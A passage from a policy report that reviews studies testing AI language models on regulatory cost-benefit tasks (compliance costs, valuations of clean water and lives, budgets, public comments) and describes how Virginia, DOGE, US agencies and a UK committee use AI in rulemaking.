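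But several readers who share a bias will not correct one another. OIRA's reviewers ask for numbers as part of their job, and agency staff write with those reviewers in mind. An agency head may read only a short briefing that includes the summary table. Numbers also still swayed people when real money was at stake and, in one experiment, when they had to stop and think for ten seconds. The effect among officials is probably in the same direction but smaller, mainly because they know the subject and have to defend their decisions. This is a guess until somebody tests it on officials.

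A good test would randomly assign each official one of several versions of the same rule. Researchers could use the entrance rule and add a language model's estimate that access is worth $6 a year to each of the 2 million disabled people, or $12 million in all. This would raise the monetized benefits from $39 million to $51 million, and the rule would go from failing to passing.

| Version | Value of access | Net benefit the official sees |
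|---|---|---|
| A | Described in words | −$11 million |
| B | $12 million, from a language model | +$1 million |
| C | $12 million, from the agency's economists | +$1 million |
| D | Described in words, as are the costs and the deaths prevented | None |

Comparing A with D would show whether officials are less likely to support a rule when its costs are in dollars but its benefit is in words. Comparing A with C would show how putting a price on access affects their decisions, and comparing B with C would show whether the source of the price matters. The researchers could also plant an error. For half of the officials who see version B or C, the file would include a survey showing that 1 million of the 2 million people already have level entrances. The $12 million should then be $6 million, and the rule should fail again. Officials would be showing automation bias if they missed the error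 more often when the figure came from a model.

Each official would approve the rule, reject it or send it back, and write down the reasons. Other researchers, who wouldn't know which version each official saw, would sort the reasons into categories such as rights, safety and net benefit. Revesz and Livermore would expect more officials to approve the rule when being able to use the front door is given a price. Espeland and Stevens would expect officials to write less about that benefit when it has a price, even if more of them approve the rule. Both predictions could be right, and counting only approvals would miss the second effect.

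Researchers would need about 110 officials for each version, or 440 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift as big as the one in the hotel experiment. Detecting a shift half that size would take about four times as many. The researchers would have to recruit from many agencies and probably from state governments too.

A second round should use teams, each with a programme manager, an economist, a lawyer and someone arguing for the building owners, because that is closer to how a rule gets made. If the teams are less swayed than the individuals, review does protect a decision from a badly supported number. The teams still would not face the threat of a lawsuit, as a real agency does. An agency willing to go further could randomly choose which of its smaller real rules get a model's estimate in the first internal briefing, then compare what happens to the rules with and without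 one.

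## Tests of AI models on cost estimates and value trade-offs

In the trial just proposed, officials would see a model's estimate, invented here, that level entrances are worth $12 million a year to disabled people. Since 2025, researchers have asked real models for such estimates and given them other parts of the analyst's job, such as costing a rule, dividing up a budget and sorting public comments. Most of the tests are small, and many used models that their developers have since replaced.

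### Hours of compliance work

*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) compares chatbots' estimates with official ones for three AI regulations. Will Rinehart works at the American Enterprise Institute, a market-oriented think tank. One California rule required businesses to assess the privacy risks of handling personal data, and another let consumers opt out of automated decisions. The third regulation, proposed by the federal Bureau of Industry and Security, would have required developers of the most advanced AI models to report to the government every quarter. Rinehart told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as a compliance officer at an affected company and estimate the hours of work. The table gives the hours per company in the first year.

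| Rule | Official | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California, automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Federal reporting | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

Rinehart concluded that the models "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs", but two of ChatGPT's first-year figures are mostly or wholly below the official ones. The conclusion is more accurate for later years. For risk assessments, California expected 18 to 36 hours a year, while ChatGPT estimated 40 to 150 and the other two models estimated 150 to 240.

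Nobody has measured what companies spend, so nobody knows which estimates are closer. The official figures are rough too. California's economists based their estimate of hours for automated decisions largely on their own understanding of the rule. The federal figure comes from dividing 5,000 hours among 15 companies, the most the agency expected to cover. If only five companies had to report, each would need 1,000 hours, which is close to Claude's answer. The prompt may also have raised the models' estimates, since a compliance officer sees the work but not the benefits. Rinehart did not ask the models what consumers gain from being able to opt out.

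His dollar totals are less reliable than the hours. He reports that Claude's and Grok's hours for risk assessments imply a cost of $47.3 billion to $74.1 billion over ten years. At the top of their range, a company would spend 580 hours in the first year and 240 in each of the next nine, a total of 2,740. At the $56.40 hourly wage he uses, that comes to about $8.1 billion for 52,326 businesses, and discounting can only lower it. His totals for the official estimates are too high by the same factor of about nine, so the models' costs are still about six times the official ones if every business has to comply. The mistake came after the models had answered, so a reviewer who checked only the AI's work would have missed it.

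In September 2025 Rinehart tried the method on a broader California bill about automated decisions, adding Google's Gemini and letting the models choose the wage rates. *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) reports ten-year costs per company from $620,000 to $8.3 million, a 13-fold spread. Part of that spread arises because the lowest figure is for a company that uses such a system and the highest is for one that develops it. But the models also disagreed about basic inputs. Gemini assumed wages of $150 to $250 an hour. Grok used $65 to $70, although its own breakdown of staff and wages averages about $80. Claude listed 92 types of business that the bill would cover, and Gemini listed 19. An agency could remove much of this variation by giving the models a fixed wage and list of business types.

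### What cleaner water is worth

Estimates of benefits are harder to test because there is often no market price to compare them with. To value wetlands and fish, agencies have used surveys of what households would pay. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, gave one such survey to six models. In the original, published in 2023, households in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins voted on policies that would improve water quality in return for a yearly tax over five years. The researchers told each model that it was advising a family of four and had to end its answer with yes or no. They varied the improvement, the area, the family's income and the tax (from $20 to $3,000 a year), and asked each question ten times.

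Alexander and Kling tested whether the models' answers were consistent with each other, because there is no correct answer to score against. Support for a policy should fall as the tax rises, a policy that delivers everything another does and more should be worth at least as much, and richer families should be willing to pay more. Two older models failed the simplest of these tests. For a family earning $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting yes every time in the first round, even at $3,000 a year, and GPT-4o mini did so 87 percent of the time at that price. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed all of these tests that the researchers could score.

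But the newest models' values were much higher than the households', averaging about four times the human figures for Sonnet 5 and about six times for Terra. For a one-level improvement in the local watershed, people would pay about $316 a year, while Sonnet 5's answers implied $1,155 and Terra's $1,623. The human figures are uncertain and in 2021 dollars, but neither fact comes close to explaining the gap.

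An error of this kind could decide whether the entrance rule passes. Suppose a survey found that disabled people would pay an average of $3 a year for level access. That would add $6 million to the benefits, leaving them $5 million below the costs. A model whose values were four times too high would estimate $12, which would add $24 million and bring the benefits to $13 million above the costs. The model's answers could still pass every consistency test. As Alexander and Kling write, passing shows that the answers are coherent, "not that they are correct".

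Models can match people's valuations much more closely. *Valuing Time in Silicon* (2025) studied the value of travel time, which transport agencies use constantly, and reports that GPT-4o's choices implied $7.92 an hour. That is about 30 percent of hourly income and similar to human estimates. Economists have published many estimates of the value of travel time, so the model may have learned the usual answer. It would have much less to draw on for a value such as the dignity of using a front door.

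When a question has no standard answer, small changes in how a model is asked can greatly change its estimate. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asked models how much money a user should accept for tolerating various inconveniences. Prompts in other languages usually produced higher amounts than prompts in English, in some cases up to a hundred times as high. For two models, the minimum rose from between €1 and €10 to at least €1,000 when the prompt was in Chinese. In Alexander and Kling's open-ended questions, letting Claude Haiku 4.5 reason before answering multiplied its estimates by 2.8.

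### Exchange rates between lives

A model's repeated choices between outcomes can also imply a rate at which it would trade one for another, even if it never states that rate. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, estimated such rates by giving 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes and requiring them to answer only "A" or "B". They used each model's answers to calculate a score, called a utility, for each outcome. The wider the gap between two outcomes' scores, the more reliably the model picks the higher-scoring one.

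For lives in different countries, they fitted a curve to the scores:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

Here *N* is the number of lives saved, and *a* and *b* differ by country. The exchange rate is the ratio between the numbers of lives in two countries that give equal scores. Suppose *a* is 1 for both Japan and the United States, while *b* is 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States. One Japanese life then scores 2.3, and so do ten American lives, because ln 10 is about 2.3. Mazeika and colleagues found roughly that rate for GPT-4o, although the model may deny any such preference if asked directly.

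American agencies give every death in a rule's total the same value. A model that helped choose which options an agency analyses could introduce unequal weights that nobody had written down. It could also treat time differently. When offered $1,000 now or more money later, GPT-4o made choices consistent with a discount rate that falls as the delay grows, whereas agencies use the same rate for every year.

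A serious weakness of the finding about lives is that the models had to pick a side. When Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, added an option to express no preference, GPT-4o treated the lives as equal. They also found that trivial changes to a survey's layout, such as reversing the order of the answers, often changed models' responses by more than the typical difference between countries.

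A cost-benefit table resembles the version without the neutral option. An analyst who asks a model for the dollar value of dignified access will probably get one, even if the model would have said that dollars are the wrong measure when given that option. The Yavapai could refuse the question about their land, but a model will reliably refuse such a question only if the prompt allows it.

Mazeika and colleagues had checked that their results held after translation and rephrasing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the surrounding task instead. Five models chose among 50 outcomes, either with no context or while working on a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The broad ranking barely changed, with saving lives above gaining money and gaining money above debt, but the exchange rates between outcomes did change. For the typical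 pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. For the price of a life in money, the ratio was 1.89.

Suppose a model's choices implied $13 million per death in one setting and 1.89 times as much, about $24.6 million, in another. The entrance rule needs about $16.7 million to break even, so it would fail at the first value and pass at the second. HHS's low and high values for a statistical life are further apart than that, but HHS publishes the whole range, while someone who asks a model once sees only one answer. Trhlik and colleagues did not test a regulatory setting. Of their five models, the smallest was the least sensitive to context and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most, so greater ability does not seem to remove the effect.

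Other tests of whether models answer consistently have had conflicting results. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that models' choices between patients changed when the researchers shuffled the order of the cases or removed earlier ones from the conversation. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026), which tested newer models, found that their attitudes to risk stayed consistent across three versions of the prompt and became more coherent when the models reasoned for longer. The two results are compatible if newer models answer consistently within one kind of task but not across different kinds.

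No study seems to have estimated a model's value of a statistical life as agencies define it, using what the model would advise people to pay for small reductions in risk. Asking a model for the figure directly would be a poor test, because it can repeat EPA's.

### Two national budgets

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, told GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to act as public policy experts and divide Spain's social budget of $390 billion, and Germany's of $1.2 trillion, among 72 categories in twelve areas. The prompt described each country's main problems and required a short justification for every line. Each model did this six times for each country, producing 48 budgets in total.

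European governments spend about 40 to 45 percent of their social budgets on pensions and older people, according to the OECD figures the researchers used for comparison. The four models allocated an average of 15.3 percent to this category in Spain and 14.1 percent in Germany. They gave housing about four times its usual share and employment about twice. The researchers suggest that models reflect what people argue about in public, where housing gets more attention than pensions.

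Another possible explanation is the prompt, which said that Spain had a housing crisis and about 28 percent youth unemployment. The comparison also exaggerates the gap. The OECD shares for pensions, health, family, unemployment, disability and housing add up to roughly the whole budget, leaving nothing for education or justice, which the models also had to fund. But even if the extra areas took a third of the money, pensions at current proportions would still get more than a quarter. Departing from current spending is also not necessarily a mistake, because governments owe pensions to people who have already paid in, while the models were allocating a budget from scratch without those obligations.

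The differences between models are harder to dismiss. In Spain, Claude gave older people 25.6 percent of the budget and GPT-4o gave them 7.9 percent, a difference of about $69 billion a year. The same model could also vary widely between runs. DeepSeek's share for health in Spain ranged from 7 to 24 percent. Claude's share for pensions stayed between 24 and 26 percent in all six Spanish runs but ranged from 15 to 26 percent in the German ones, so a model that gives consistent answers on one problem may not do so on another.

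The models also justified their budgets in different terms. GPT-4o used the word "billion" about 400 times per country, nearly once for each line it had to justify, typically to state what a sum would ensure. Grok did this less often. Claude and DeepSeek wrote mostly about support, care, integration and the programmes the money would fund. All four had the same instructions, so an official's choice of model could affect whether a budget's justification focuses on sums of money or on purposes. However, these word counts can't show what produced the allocations.

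### Comments and draft rules

An early trial of AI rule-writing is now mainly of historical interest. Raso (2025), in *AI-Generated Regulation*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a Department of Transportation proposal on refunds for late baggage, together with the public comments, and asked for a final rule. The draft was cursory and ignored some issues that commenters had raised. It made several changes to the proposal, all of which favoured the airlines. For domestic flights, the department's final rule required a refund after a 12-hour delay, while Claude's draft required one after 18 hours.

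Airlines had sent 14 of the roughly 29 comments, and consumer groups had sent four. When Raso supplied only four comments, balanced between the two sides, Claude went back to 12 hours. Raso concluded that the model was responding more to the number of comments than to their strength. The smaller set also contained different arguments, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of number and strength. Still, an agency is supposed to weigh comments by their reasons rather than their number, so it would want to check any newer model for this effect.

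Some agencies already use AI to sort public comments, which looks like a safer job. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, ran four models on 1,260 comments about a Department of Agriculture rule on which foods shops must stock if they accept food benefits. The models identified whether a comment supported or opposed the rule with 93 to 96 percent accuracy, but they agreed far less about what the comments were saying. When they could choose their own labels for the main argument, all four settled on the same theme for only 1.4 percent of comments. For example, when a convenience store worker wrote that stocking requirements would leave perishable food to spoil, one model labelled the argument as the burden on small stores and another as wasted inventory.

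Some of this disagreement is only about wording. When the researchers gave the models a list of 17 themes drawn up by nutrition experts, full agreement rose to 29.9 percent. Najera and colleagues argue that the list hides disagreement instead of settling it. Espeland and Stevens would recognize the problem. A comment that makes two points has to be assigned to one theme, and the agency's summary then reports only that theme. People who sort comments face the same difficulty, but if an agency uses one model for every comment, that model's way of sorting affects the whole record.

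*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), the largest test so far, collected 42.3 million public comments on federal rules from 2016 to 2026. For 558 rulemakings, it asked models how the proposed rule should change and compared their answers with the comments. Only 18 to 30 percent of the models' claims matched one made by a human commenter. Where a model and a commenter addressed the same point, most models agreed least often with labor unions. GPT-4o mini agreed with unions 38 percent of the time and with government bodies 68 percent of the time. The gap was smaller for GPT-5, which agreed with unions 61 percent of the time and with industry, the group it agreed with most, 68 percent of the time.

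The kinds of reasons differed even more. The table compares claims from GPT-5 mini with those from human commenters.

| Share of claims | Human commenters | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural arguments | 15.7% | 60.3% |
| Normative arguments, about what is right or fair | 26.6% | 4.5% |
| Arguments from personal experience | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| Opposing the proposal | 30.4% | 5.1% |

If the entrance rule were one of these proposals, the model would probably ask for a clearer definition of "main entrance" and a longer deadline, and would be much less likely to write that sending people to the side door is humiliating. The wording of the question may partly explain this, since asking how a rule should change invites amendments more than objections of principle. But Spangher and colleagues also told models to write as particular kinds of commenter, including labor unions, and this did little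 to change which real arguments they covered. Nobody told these models to do a cost-benefit analysis, so the shortage of moral argument arose without any dollar figures.

### Which results newer models may overturn

Raso's thin draft and Grok's inconsistent wages reflect the limits of models that are now one or two generations old. A current model should produce fuller drafts with fewer arithmetic errors. Models can change quickly. Alexander and Kling found that older models would accept almost any tax for clean water, while the newest passed tests that economists apply to human surveys. DOCKET's results may also be dated, because the newest model that Spangher and colleagues tested was GPT-5, which they ran at a low reasoning setting.

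Making a model more capable does not settle how much of a budget should go to pensions instead of housing, or whether a complaint about spoiled food is about cost or waste. Sonnet 5 and Terra both reason coherently about the same river, but their answers differ by hundreds of dollars a year. A better model might predict more accurately what people would pay, and researchers can check those predictions against surveys, but they can't check in the same way whether willingness to pay is the right basis for the decision. A more capable model will probably argue more convincingly for whichever basis the prompt assumes.

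### The test nobody has run

Existing benchmarks for regulatory work cover less than a full impact analysis. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) measures how well models judge whether an AI system's documentation complies with the EU's AI Act. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) scores models' answers to questions about the same law. Neither tests estimates of what a rule would cost or whom it would help. No published study appears to have tested a model on writing a full impact analysis of a proposed rule, including the baseline, the alternatives and the effects that have no price.

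Models were probably trained on the analyses agencies have already published, so a good result on an old rule might only reflect recall of the published analysis. Researchers could instead use rules that agencies have not yet proposed, or invented ones like the entrance rule. Economists could score each analysis, without knowing who wrote it, on the scale that Ellig and McLaughlin used for agencies' own work. The file could include higher rents, to test whether the model mistakenly counts them as a cost to society. Each model should write the analysis many times, with and without an instruction that it may leave a benefit unpriced, so that researchers can count how often it reports access as a dollar value, as a number of people, or not at all.

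## How governments already use AI to analyse regulations

Virginia has used an AI tool to estimate the costs and benefits of its existing regulations, even though no study appears to have tested a model on a full impact analysis. US federal agencies mostly use AI for other steps, such as finding rules to repeal, drafting text and sorting public comments. In Britain, the committee that reviews departments' impact assessments has tried using AI to draft its opinions.

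Most published accounts come from officials who promote these tools, companies that sell them or groups that oppose them. These accounts describe what a tool can produce and what an agency meant to do with it, but they don't compare the decisions officials made with the tool to those they would have made without it.

DOGE, in the second row of the table, is the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk used to lead.

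| Who | Documented | Only planned or promised | Does the tool estimate costs and benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | A 2025 pilot that reviewed existing regulations | Copies of the pilot in federal agencies | Yes, roughly |
| DOGE, at the housing department | Slides and instructions for reviewers | Deleting half of all federal regulations; an economic estimate | Not yet, though one criterion compares costs with benefits |
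| Department of Transportation | A demonstration, one unpublished draft rule, comment sorting | Routine drafting of rules by AI | No account mentions it |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Ranking studies; a pilot that summarizes comments | Picking out the substantive comments | No |
| Treasury | A strategy that lists sorting and reviewing regulatory documents | The strategy mixes current and planned uses | No, apart from effects on the budget |
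| UK Regulatory Policy Committee | A trial of drafting opinions | Early feedback for departments | No, it checks other people's estimates |

### Virginia's rough estimates

Virginia officials had spent several years cutting regulations by hand before they tried AI. Governor Glenn Youngkin, who took office in 2022, first wanted to cut regulatory requirements by a quarter. Soon after reaching that target, he ordered a statewide review by AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own (Office of the Governor of Virginia, *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51*, 2025). The public broadcaster WHRO (2025) reported that Vulcan Technologies, a start-up, had a three-month, $150,000 contract for the work. That is about a fifth of what a federal agency spent on one major analysis in the 1990s.

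The fullest account comes from Reeve Bull, who ran the state's Office of Regulatory Management and had earlier worked with Jerry Ellig on a study of how judges treat agencies' economic analysis. Bull explains in *AI-Empowered Regulatory Reform* that the tool compared each regulation with the statute it cites and classified each requirement as mandatory or discretionary. A tool like this can also flag conflicts, such as an agency charging a $200 fee when the statute allows only $100. In Reason, a libertarian magazine, Vulcan describes its software as a neutral "administrative lawyer in a box".

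The tool also does cost-benefit analysis. A very preliminary analysis takes about 20 seconds, and a fuller one takes 15 to 20 minutes because the tool searches the web for studies to cite. Where it can't find a source, it makes what Bull calls an "educated guess" and discloses this. He says the tool does this reliably if its instructions are explicit, although public versions of the same models are too eager to please. The tool can use these estimates to draw a heat map showing which regulations have especially high costs or low benefits, so that officials know where to look first.

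The argument for a quick AI analysis is that most rules never get a cost-benefit analysis. Bull notes that less than 2 percent of federal regulations count as economically significant, and that few of those get dollar figures for every cost and benefit. Federal agencies also do the analysis only once, before a rule takes effect. Presidents have asked them to review old rules, but agencies that could choose for themselves changed little. When there would otherwise be no estimate, a rough one may be good enough for choosing which rules to study properly. Bull agrees that an agency shouldn't rely on the AI's analysis alone.

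If an AI tool overvalued every benefit by a factor of four, ranking rules by their ratio of benefits to costs would still put them in the same order. Claude Sonnet 5's estimates exceeded households' own values for cleaner water by about that much. But models' errors seem to differ by subject, since GPT-4o came close to human figures on the value of travel time. A tool that was accurate about travel but valued cleaner water four times too highly would make transport rules look worse than they should relative to water rules, and officials would look for cuts in the wrong place.

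Benefits that nobody has priced are a harder problem. For the entrance rule, public sources might give the tool the cost of building work and the number of fatal falls, but not the value of being able to use the front door. The rule would fail if the tool left that value blank and pass if it guessed $12 a year for each disabled person. The tool would disclose the guess in its analysis, but a heat map wouldn't show that a colour was based on a guess unless someone designed it to. Bull doesn't say whether Virginia's map showed this.

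Virginia also used AI to compare its regulations with other states'. In Bull's example, if Wyoming requires half as many training hours for a profession and there is no evidence of poor results, Virginia should consider whether its own requirement is too high. This is a sensible question, but it puts the burden of proof on the stricter rule. Often nobody has studied the results in either state, so the lack of evidence favours the looser rule. The same comparison could show where Virginia's rules are too lax, but Bull doesn't propose using it for that.

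Bull credits the four-year campaign as a whole with streamlining over 35 percent of regulatory requirements, cutting over 49 percent of the words in guidance documents and saving Virginians $1.4 billion a year. The first 25 percentage points of streamlining came before the AI pilot. He doesn't separate what the tool contributed from what officials did by hand, report how often its estimates were wrong, or subtract any benefits people lost when requirements were removed. Officials had already gone through the code line by line, so they could have tested the tool on sections they had reviewed and counted how often it agreed with them.

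Youngkin's term ended in January 2026. His regulatory office existed under an executive order, so the next governor could close it by replacing the order. BillTrack50's *VA SB679* (2026) records a bill, introduced on 14 January, that would write the office into law. Two days later, the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *End of Administration Report* (2026) presented the campaign as a way to lower the cost of living. After leaving the job, Bull wrote that Virginia had "the opportunity" to build on its work with AI, which suggests that the decision was now up to his successors.

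### DOGE's list of regulations to delete

DOGE had a much larger plan to review some 200,000 federal regulations with an AI tool. The Washington Post obtained a DOGE presentation about the tool dated 1 July 2025. According to Fox Business' *DOGE develops innovative AI tool to eliminate unnecessary federal regulations*, the presentation identified about 100,000 regulations for possible elimination, on the ground that federal law no longer required them. According to Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*, agencies were to finish their own lists by 1 September, and DOGE would combine them into one "delete list". A White House spokesperson told E&E News that the administration was exploring "all options" (*Trump team eyes deep reg cuts with help from AI*).

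The tool became known as SweetREX, after Christopher Sweet, a DOGE associate. The advocacy group Democracy Forward used freedom of information requests to get the slides and instructions that DOGE gave to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). These documents, HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), describe the intended process. The model reads a section of a regulation and the statutes behind it, then recommends keeping the section, deleting it or deleting part of it. It enters each recommendation in a spreadsheet with one row per section, where staff agree or disagree. The software uses their answers to draft the repeal. After the public comment period, it groups the comments by argument and drafts the final rule.

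The instructions tell staff that the proposed eliminations are "the default case". An official who wants to keep something that the tool would delete should write three or four sentences explaining why it is essential, while an official who wants to delete something that the tool would keep needs about one sentence. If the tool marks 200 sections for deletion, a reviewer who disagrees about half of them has to write 300 to 400 sentences, while a reviewer who agrees with every deletion writes none.

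The form therefore puts the burden of production on whoever wants to keep a rule, without requiring any dollar figures. In the entrance example, the tool would first check whether the statute requires level entrances. If its answer was no, an official could still defend the rule, but the guide suggests arguing from the agency's core mission, its statutory obligations or the integrity of its programmes. An argument from dignity would have to fit under one of those. Lawyers would then edit the drafts, and the agency would still have to publish its reasons for a repeal.

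The documents mostly describe cost-benefit analysis as a future feature. DOGE gave the model nine criteria, drawn from a Supreme Court decision and a 2025 executive order. One covers regulations whose costs to private parties "appear to outweigh public benefits, based on a high-level policy consideration". But the slide on the model's inputs lists only legal texts, so the model would have had to judge costs and benefits without data on either. According to another slide, a basic economic impact will be included, and a complex one will follow in a month or so. The tool clearly did produce a count of the words it would eliminate.

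DOGE's estimates of the time saved look too optimistic. One slide puts the lawyers' work on a regulatory section at 30 hours without the tool and 1.2 hours with it, including 12 minutes to analyse and answer more than 100,000 comments. In FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, a former Labor Department employee called the assumptions about reviewing comments without AI "wildly incorrect", because the work often took weeks even on rules the department was trying to issue quickly.

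It is unclear how much of this happened. A person familiar with the documents told FedScoop that neither these nor the Federal Register shows whether HUD rescinded any rule on the tool's advice. HUD's public inventory of AI uses doesn't list the tool, and the department's press office didn't answer questions about it. Some examples in the reviewers' guide, including one on sugar, come from farm marketing rules, which HUD does not administer, so DOGE probably prepared the guide for other agencies too.

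The administration's 2026 plan to change or repeal 702 rules is far smaller than a list of 100,000, but the two counts may not be comparable. DOGE's tool works section by section, and a single rule can contain many sections.

If HUD staff filled in the spreadsheets, they created the best available record of how officials respond to such a tool. Each row would show the model's recommendation, whether the reviewer agreed and the reviewer's reason. If reviewers very rarely disagreed, it could mean that the tool was accurate, that staff accepted its output without enough checking, or that they didn't think it was worth arguing. Researchers could start to separate these explanations by asking other lawyers to judge a sample of the same sections without seeing the model's answer.

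### Draft rules at the Transportation Department

The Department of Transportation wants to use AI to write new rules as well. ProPublica reported on the plan in January 2026, based on department records and interviews with six employees. In December 2025, more than 100 staff had watched a demonstration of the department's version of Gemini, Google's AI model. One attendee recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations. The presenter took a topic from the audience, typed in some keywords and got a document that resembled a proposed rule. One employee noticed that it seemed to lack the regulatory text, which is the legally binding part.

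Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted to go from an idea to a draft rule ready for OIRA in 30 days, and thought Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to write the draft. According to meeting notes, he said the department didn't need a perfect rule or even a very good one, just one that was "good enough."

ProPublica's sources were worried employees who asked for anonymity, so they may have remembered the worst moments most clearly. The quotations from Zerzan, however, come from meeting notes. The only rule anyone has linked to the plan is an unpublished Federal Aviation Administration rule, which a staff member said the department had drafted with AI. Two senior technology officials elsewhere in the administration doubted the department's claim to be leading a broader effort, and one called it "very much a marketing thing".

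The report does not say whether Gemini would estimate costs and benefits. But the department prepares an economic analysis for every rulemaking, so someone would have to produce one within the same 30 days. The department has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers. The presenter expected the remaining staff to catch Gemini's errors, but overloaded people are the most likely to skip checks.

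### Sorting studies and comments

EPA's inventory of AI uses has 82 items, but most are modest. *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (National Law Review, 2026), by lawyers at Greenberg Traurig, reviews the inventory and concludes that adoption is "much more aspirational than real". Many items are for scheduling, comparing documents or answering technical support questions. None of the uses it describes estimates the costs or benefits of a rule, so EPA's listed AI tools do not fill the gap left by its decision to stop putting a dollar value on cleaner air.

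Some of the listed tools could still influence an estimate. EPA uses machine learning to rank the scientific studies its staff should read when they revise air quality standards. If studies of very clean air ranked low, staff might read them late or not at all, and so have less evidence about the benefits of a stricter standard. One regional office is testing a model that summarizes public comments and drafts replies. EPA says the model is not the principal basis for any decision, so the agency doesn't classify it as high-impact, which would bring closer oversight.

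The U.S. Department of the Treasury (2025) published a strategy in which AI classifies, extracts information from and reviews large numbers of regulatory and financial documents. According to the strategy, machine learning also helps the department analyse "fiscal impacts", or effects on the government's budget. These differ from a rule's costs and benefits, which exclude transfers such as tax payments. The strategy doesn't mention a tool for finding rules to repeal. The National Taxpayers Union's *Keeping Humans in the Loop* reports 60 uses of AI at the tax service alone, listed in an inventory that the group welcomes as a step towards transparency.

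Agencies most often use AI in rulemaking to sort comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a model to classify each commenter as supporting a proposed rule, opposing it or neutral. The Transportation Department uses AI agents to categorize comments and detect their tone, according to a Bloomberg story excerpted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). These tools replace dull work once done by contractors, who used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces, as the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese recalls in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*.

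Models are good at judging whether commenters support or oppose a rule, but an agency has to answer their reasons, and the models that Najera and colleagues tested seldom agreed on the main reason. Counts of support and opposition are also easy to inflate. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, describes how Southern California's air regulators rejected a rule to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it. How much the comments affected the vote is hard to say.

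In DOGE's slides, once the model has grouped the comments, staff select the arguments they believe should be in the final rule. An agency that used this step to leave out a serious objection would risk losing in court, since judges expect it to respond to significant comments. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights worries about deliberate filtering, such as an instruction to ignore any comment that mentions race. He bases this on DOGE's review of humanities grants, which came to light in a lawsuit. DOGE staff asked ChatGPT to say, in fewer than 120 characters, whether individual grants fell under the diversity programmes that officials wanted to eliminate. Walter doesn't claim that any agency has filtered comments this way.

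### A British reviewer's trial

The UK's Regulatory Policy Committee judges the quality of the impact assessments that government departments write for their proposed regulations. In a blog post, the committee (2025) described several months of experiments with AI. The tools took good minutes, searched hundreds of the committee's past opinions faster and more thoroughly than staff could, and wrote acceptable first drafts of routine documents.

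The committee also wrote a long master prompt that made a model draft opinions in the committee's style. The model's judgement was hard to adjust. With a critical setting it raised unhelpful objections to everything, and with a lenient one it missed real gaps in the analysis. The range in between was narrow, and the right setting depended on the quality of the assessment, which the committee was using the model to evaluate.

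The model could check whether an assessment had followed the Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to appraising policies, but not whether the assumptions were defensible in the circumstances. For the entrance rule, such a tool could confirm that the agency had set a baseline, applied the right discount rate and calculated a break-even point of $5.50 per person. It couldn't determine whether access is worth $5.50 or whether 2 million people lack it.

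The committee published no error rates, it has an interest in finding that expert reviewers are still necessary, and the models it used are about a year old. But it had little reason to play down the tool's strengths, because the government wants public bodies to use AI. Its complaint is also specific enough for others to test. They could give a newer model a set of past assessments, some sound and some with errors planted in the assumptions, and count the errors it misses and the objections it invents.

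The committee is considering training the system on its past opinions, though it admits that this might only make the system better at copying its house style. It is also considering letting departments get AI feedback on an assessment before the formal review. This might catch basic mistakes early, but the committee wonders whether analysts would then learn to satisfy the tool without improving the analysis.

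### Errors, disclosure and the courts

Public evidence of AI errors in official documents is limited compared with the warnings about them. Skerry quotes a legal complaint alleging that, according to news reports, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Food and Drug Administration relied on false information generated by AI. The complaint comes from an opponent of the practice and doesn't show that an invented study affected a rule. Three people recalled that the presenter at the Transportation Department's demonstration showed little concern that Gemini might produce made-up information.

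The National Student Legal Defense Network sued the Department of Education in October 2025. The group says the department appears to have used AI to review and answer public comments, and it wants the department to disclose how much it used AI in rulemaking.

Someone who objects to a regulation may have to sue to learn whether a model helped write it or estimate its benefits, because the existing disclosure requirements cover AI tools but not individual regulations. A 2022 law requires agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, but EPA doesn't make every item in its inventory public, and HUD's inventory doesn't include SweetREX.

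Formal guidance mostly encourages agencies to use AI. In an April 2025 memorandum, OMB told them to speed up adoption while maintaining governance and public trust. Skerry, whose group opposes AI in rulemaking altogether, thinks speed comes first in practice. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, has studied the use of algorithms to review old rules. It notes that a presidential order described AI as a way "to accelerate regulatory reform" in 2020, well before DOGE existed. ACUS has also suggested that agencies might prioritise transparency, which would help outsiders review their AI-based decisions, but it can't compel them to do so.

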